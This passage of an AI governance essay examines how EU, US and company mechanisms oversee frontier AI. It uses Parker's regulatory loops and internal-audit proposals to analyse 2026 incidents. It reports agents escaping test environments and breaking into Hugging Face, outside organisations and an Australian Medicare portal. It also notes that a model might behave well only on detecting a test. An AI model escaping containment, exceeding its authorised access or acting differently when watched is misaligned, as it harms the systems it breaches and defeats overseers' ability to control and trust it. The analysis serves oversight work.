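On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. In the most serious cases the Act also lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. This power is the closest any of these laws comes to Parker's final threat, the loss of a licence.

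The first test of these rules came soon, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment during the summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

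No formal proceedings had opened by 6 December 2026. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that they could begin that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The process so far looks like the enforcement pyramid, because the office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers during the year before it had any powers, then accepted voluntary documents, and became more formal when these proved inadequate.

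The exemption for research could stop the office from going further. Both incidents happened during testing, which some lawyers argue the Act does not cover. If they are right, the office can check how a company manages the models it sells but not the tests in which these agents escaped. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

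Staffing is another limit. Before the new powers took effect, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The figures of 40 and 160 may not cover quite the same jobs, but the gap is large.

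The office can get some expertise from outside. It may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, under procedures described in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A panel of independent scientists can also vote to send the office an alert, which allows the office to demand information or test the model. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

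### Which laws reach the third loop

Of the four sets of rules, only the EU's rules for general-purpose models come close today to Parker's third loop, in which a regulator uses companies' self-evaluations to judge whether the law is working. Under the Code, a company must assess at least once a year whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it, and give the assessment to the AI Office. The office can compare the assessment with the company's incident reports and, if it has doubts, test the model. The escapes of summer 2026 gave the office a reason to do so, and its response will show whether the third loop works in practice.

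SB 53 mostly requires companies to plan. California can punish a company that breaks its promises or hides an incident, but the law gives the state no power to test a model and no clear way to reject a framework that covers every topic badly. The state must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, without naming companies, which could show legislators where the law is failing. New York's law goes a little further by setting up an oversight office, but the office has not started work under the Act. The EU's high-risk rules could reach the third loop, because national authorities will be able to compare a company's records with complaints from the public, but companies don't have to keep those records until December 2027.

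None of these laws gives affected people the role that Parker wanted for them. The closest is the right to complain about a high-risk system, which will help a rejected job applicant more than someone harmed by a general-purpose model. The Commission has to hear OpenAI's or Anthropic's answer to its preliminary findings before fining the company, but the Act gives no right to be heard to the organisations that the companies' agents hacked.

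## Internal audit and outside review in AI companies

Most of the risk management that these laws require happens inside companies, where regulators rarely see it. Someone in the company has to check whether the procedures work and tell people who can change them. Banks and listed companies usually give this job to internal audit, a unit that is independent of senior management and reports to the board.

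People also use "internal audit" loosely for any test a company runs on its own products. For example, an AI company might pay a team to try to trick its chatbot into helping with a cyberattack. An internal auditor in the strict sense would review that test, asking whether the team had enough time, whether it tried the right attacks and whether managers acted on what it found.

### The Three Lines Model

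The strict sense of "internal audit" comes from the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors publishes to help organisations divide responsibility for risk. Suppose an AI company is about to release a model that knows far more biology than its last one. The development team is the first line and is responsible for the risk. It tests whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and it builds filters to block dangerous answers. Risk and compliance staff are the second line. They advise and challenge the developers, for example by asking whether any of the testers was a biologist.

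Internal audit, the third line, examines how the other two lines did their jobs. It might find that the risk staff received the test results the evening before a release, or that they objected to six releases without delaying any. It reports its findings directly to the board.

Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that a board needs internal audit because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell directors what they want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the account the chief risk officer gives it of how large the risks are.

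Schuett draws on corporate governance rather than on Parker, so connecting the two is an interpretation. Internal auditors report to the board. This eases the dilemma that Parker's compliance officers face, because auditors don't have to help the business get what it wants or answer to the managers they criticise. But their findings normally stay inside the company, so internal audit can improve a company's evaluation of itself (Parker's second loop) without giving a regulator anything to use in the third.

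### Schuett's argument and its limits

When Schuett wrote, none of the leading AI companies appeared from public information to have an internal audit function. He thought this was a serious gap because their safety tests can mislead them. A company may never test for a particular ability, and laboratory results may not hold in the real world. The people who run tests during training often built the model themselves and want to release it. A model might also behave well only because it has detected the test. Auditors could question how the company chooses its tests, and sit in on discussions of the results to dispute optimistic readings.

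Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, including its promise to pause development if the safeguards are too weak for what a model can do. Because a pause is extremely expensive, the staff involved have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett feared that staff would tick boxes, which is close to what other scholars call symbolic compliance. Auditors would look for this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents.

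Schuett also suggested that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. If an engineer thinks a model is dangerous and their research lead threatens to fire them, the engineer could go to the auditors, who could take the matter to the board. The information would stay inside the company, which matters when a leak could do harm. Schuett acknowledged that auditors don't typically do this.

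Schuett conceded that internal audit has three limits. First, it slows companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thought auditors would plausibly have found flaws that took weeks or months more to fix. He considered such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, though a company whose competitors don't wait may disagree. Second, senior managers can capture the auditors through informal influence, so he also wanted outside auditors and independent testers. Third, the quality of an audit depends on the people who do it, and few people understand both auditing and AI.

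Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, since careful companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors. Fraud also leaves financial records that auditors know how to read, while methods for auditing frontier AI did not yet exist. Schuett did not want to rely on companies to set up internal audit voluntarily, and argued that regulation might eventually have to require it.

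### Design choices

Under Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice, a company that signs the Code has to make someone responsible for assessing whether it manages systemic risks adequately, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. An internal audit function could do this work, but the company decides who does it and how. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices, partly to help companies carry out this commitment.

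| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models; the systems around them, such as access controls and monitoring; governance, such as release decisions; or all three | Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but go out of date fastest and disrupt releases most |
| Staffing | In-house auditors, an outside firm, or outside specialists under an in-house head of audit | Outsiders raise fewer doubts about independence, while insiders expose fewer secrets |
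| Frequency | Yearly, half-yearly or quarterly, at short notice, or continuous | Frequent audits stay relevant but take up more of the staff's time |
| Access | Policies and organisation charts; internal reports; interviews and incident records; or logs, code and test results | Technical access makes for a better audit but raises the risk of a leak |

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team under an in-house head of audit, because the company can then give auditors different levels of access. They also want audits to run at different intervals. According to figures they cite, major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit of a model would be out of date for most of the year. A yearly review of how the board approves releases might be enough, because that process changes slowly.

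They argue that audits of systems and governance become more important as safety comes to depend on the company's controls as well as on the model. Anthropic's experience supports this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, to the three break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed in July, and explained that all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. In these tests, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. An auditor would have had a fair chance of finding this mistake by examining the test environment, but could easily have missed it by examining only the model.

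Preparing for an outside review helped Anthropic find the fourth case and correct its own investigation before the reviewers had written anything. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, and missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

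The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes another, longer lapse that the company had disclosed: an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers (automated filters), which it had not noticed at the time. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. Routinely checking that safeguards are switched on is ordinary work for an internal auditor.

### What METR found at Anthropic

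Anthropic publishes reports on the catastrophic risks from its models, and METR has reviewed several sections of these reports. METR belongs outside the three lines because it does not work for Anthropic's board and it publishes its findings.

In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but not with Anthropic's argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how its staff used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had been able to use only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

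The August report concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this work for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

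The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These reviews are close to what Parker wanted from the second loop, because they test how the company evaluated itself as well as what it concluded. But if the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do much damage, it may rise as they improve, and the company will then depend on the safeguards that METR doubted.

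In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

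Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. In mid-October, it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such arrangements to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

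Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

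METR's reviews are critical enough to suggest that these ties have not silenced it. But Gyges is right about authority, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent. The EU's AI Office has a stronger position on paper, since it can legally demand access to a model.

### OpenAI's reviews and the three dismissals

OpenAI changed its procedures after a research model gained limited internet access. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument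 about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and added formal reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to continually test whether the containment holds. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

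The review before staff use is particularly valuable because the EU's rules deal poorly with models that a company hasn't released. Its strength as a check depends on who carries it out. If the reviewers answer to the managers who want the model, they are a second line of defence, and the company still needs someone to check on them. An internal auditor could count how many models the reviewers had held back, or order an unannounced halt and time how long it took.

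All these procedures depend on employees who are willing to object, and a dispute at OpenAI that autumn raised doubts about how safe that is. On 9 October the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

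The researchers rejected this account and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the explanation given was that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An AI company has good reasons to control sensitive information, since a careless disclosure could help a thief or a competitor. But outside reviewers learn much of what they need from employees. Parker relied on insiders to carry information and complaints between a company and the outside world, and this dispute concerns that role. Even if OpenAI was entirely right about its policies, other employees may conclude that they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly with an evaluator.

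On Parker's theory, it matters who decides whether an insider went too far, because if management alone decides, insiders can contest its decisions only as long as management tolerates this. California's whistleblower protections cover certain reports to the state's attorney general, but they don't obviously cover a conversation with a private evaluator. A company could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance what staff may tell evaluators, and by having internal audit report to the board on any dismissal that involves such contact. These remedies are inferences from Parker and Schuett, neither of whom wrote about the case.

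OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover assessors' discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and how disputes are resolved. They may give staff clearer rules for talking to METR than the dismissed researchers had, but like Anthropic's arrangement, they are voluntary.

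### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

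*The Open Corporation* came out more than two decades before such agents existed, so applying Parker's loops to the breach is an interpretation. The first loop is correcting the problem, which here meant stopping the agent, finding out what it had reached and telling whoever ran the portal. How badly this loop failed depends on when OpenAI's staff knew. If they knew in June, the problem was disclosure, because the company's silence left the government unable to check its own records or repair the portal for about three months. If they found out only later, the company's monitoring had missed a break-in at a government service, and a rule requiring prompt reports would not have helped until someone noticed.

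The second loop involves finding out why the problem arose and whether there were others like it. OpenAI did eventually report on this, and by 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, October 2026). So many cases in two months suggest a weakness in how the company contained or watched its agents, rather than a single unlucky test. A regulator that had received the reports as they came in might have seen the pattern by July.

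The third loop could hardly start, because the Australian government can't judge a company's controls from an incident it hasn't heard about. The EU's Code would have required OpenAI to report a serious cybersecurity breach within days of learning of it, but to the AI Office in Brussels, not to the Australian government. To protect the next victim, a law would also have to make the company tell the owner of the system its agent broke into. The deadline could run from when staff first have reason to suspect a breach, so that a company gains nothing by investigating slowly.

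An internal auditor could sample incidents and trace each one from the first alert to the board and to the people affected. In the Medicare case, such an audit would have shown who knew what in June and who decided whether to tell the government. Neither the audit nor faster reporting would have prevented the break-in. To prevent it, someone had to test the agent's containment before June and have enough authority to stop the work if the containment failed.
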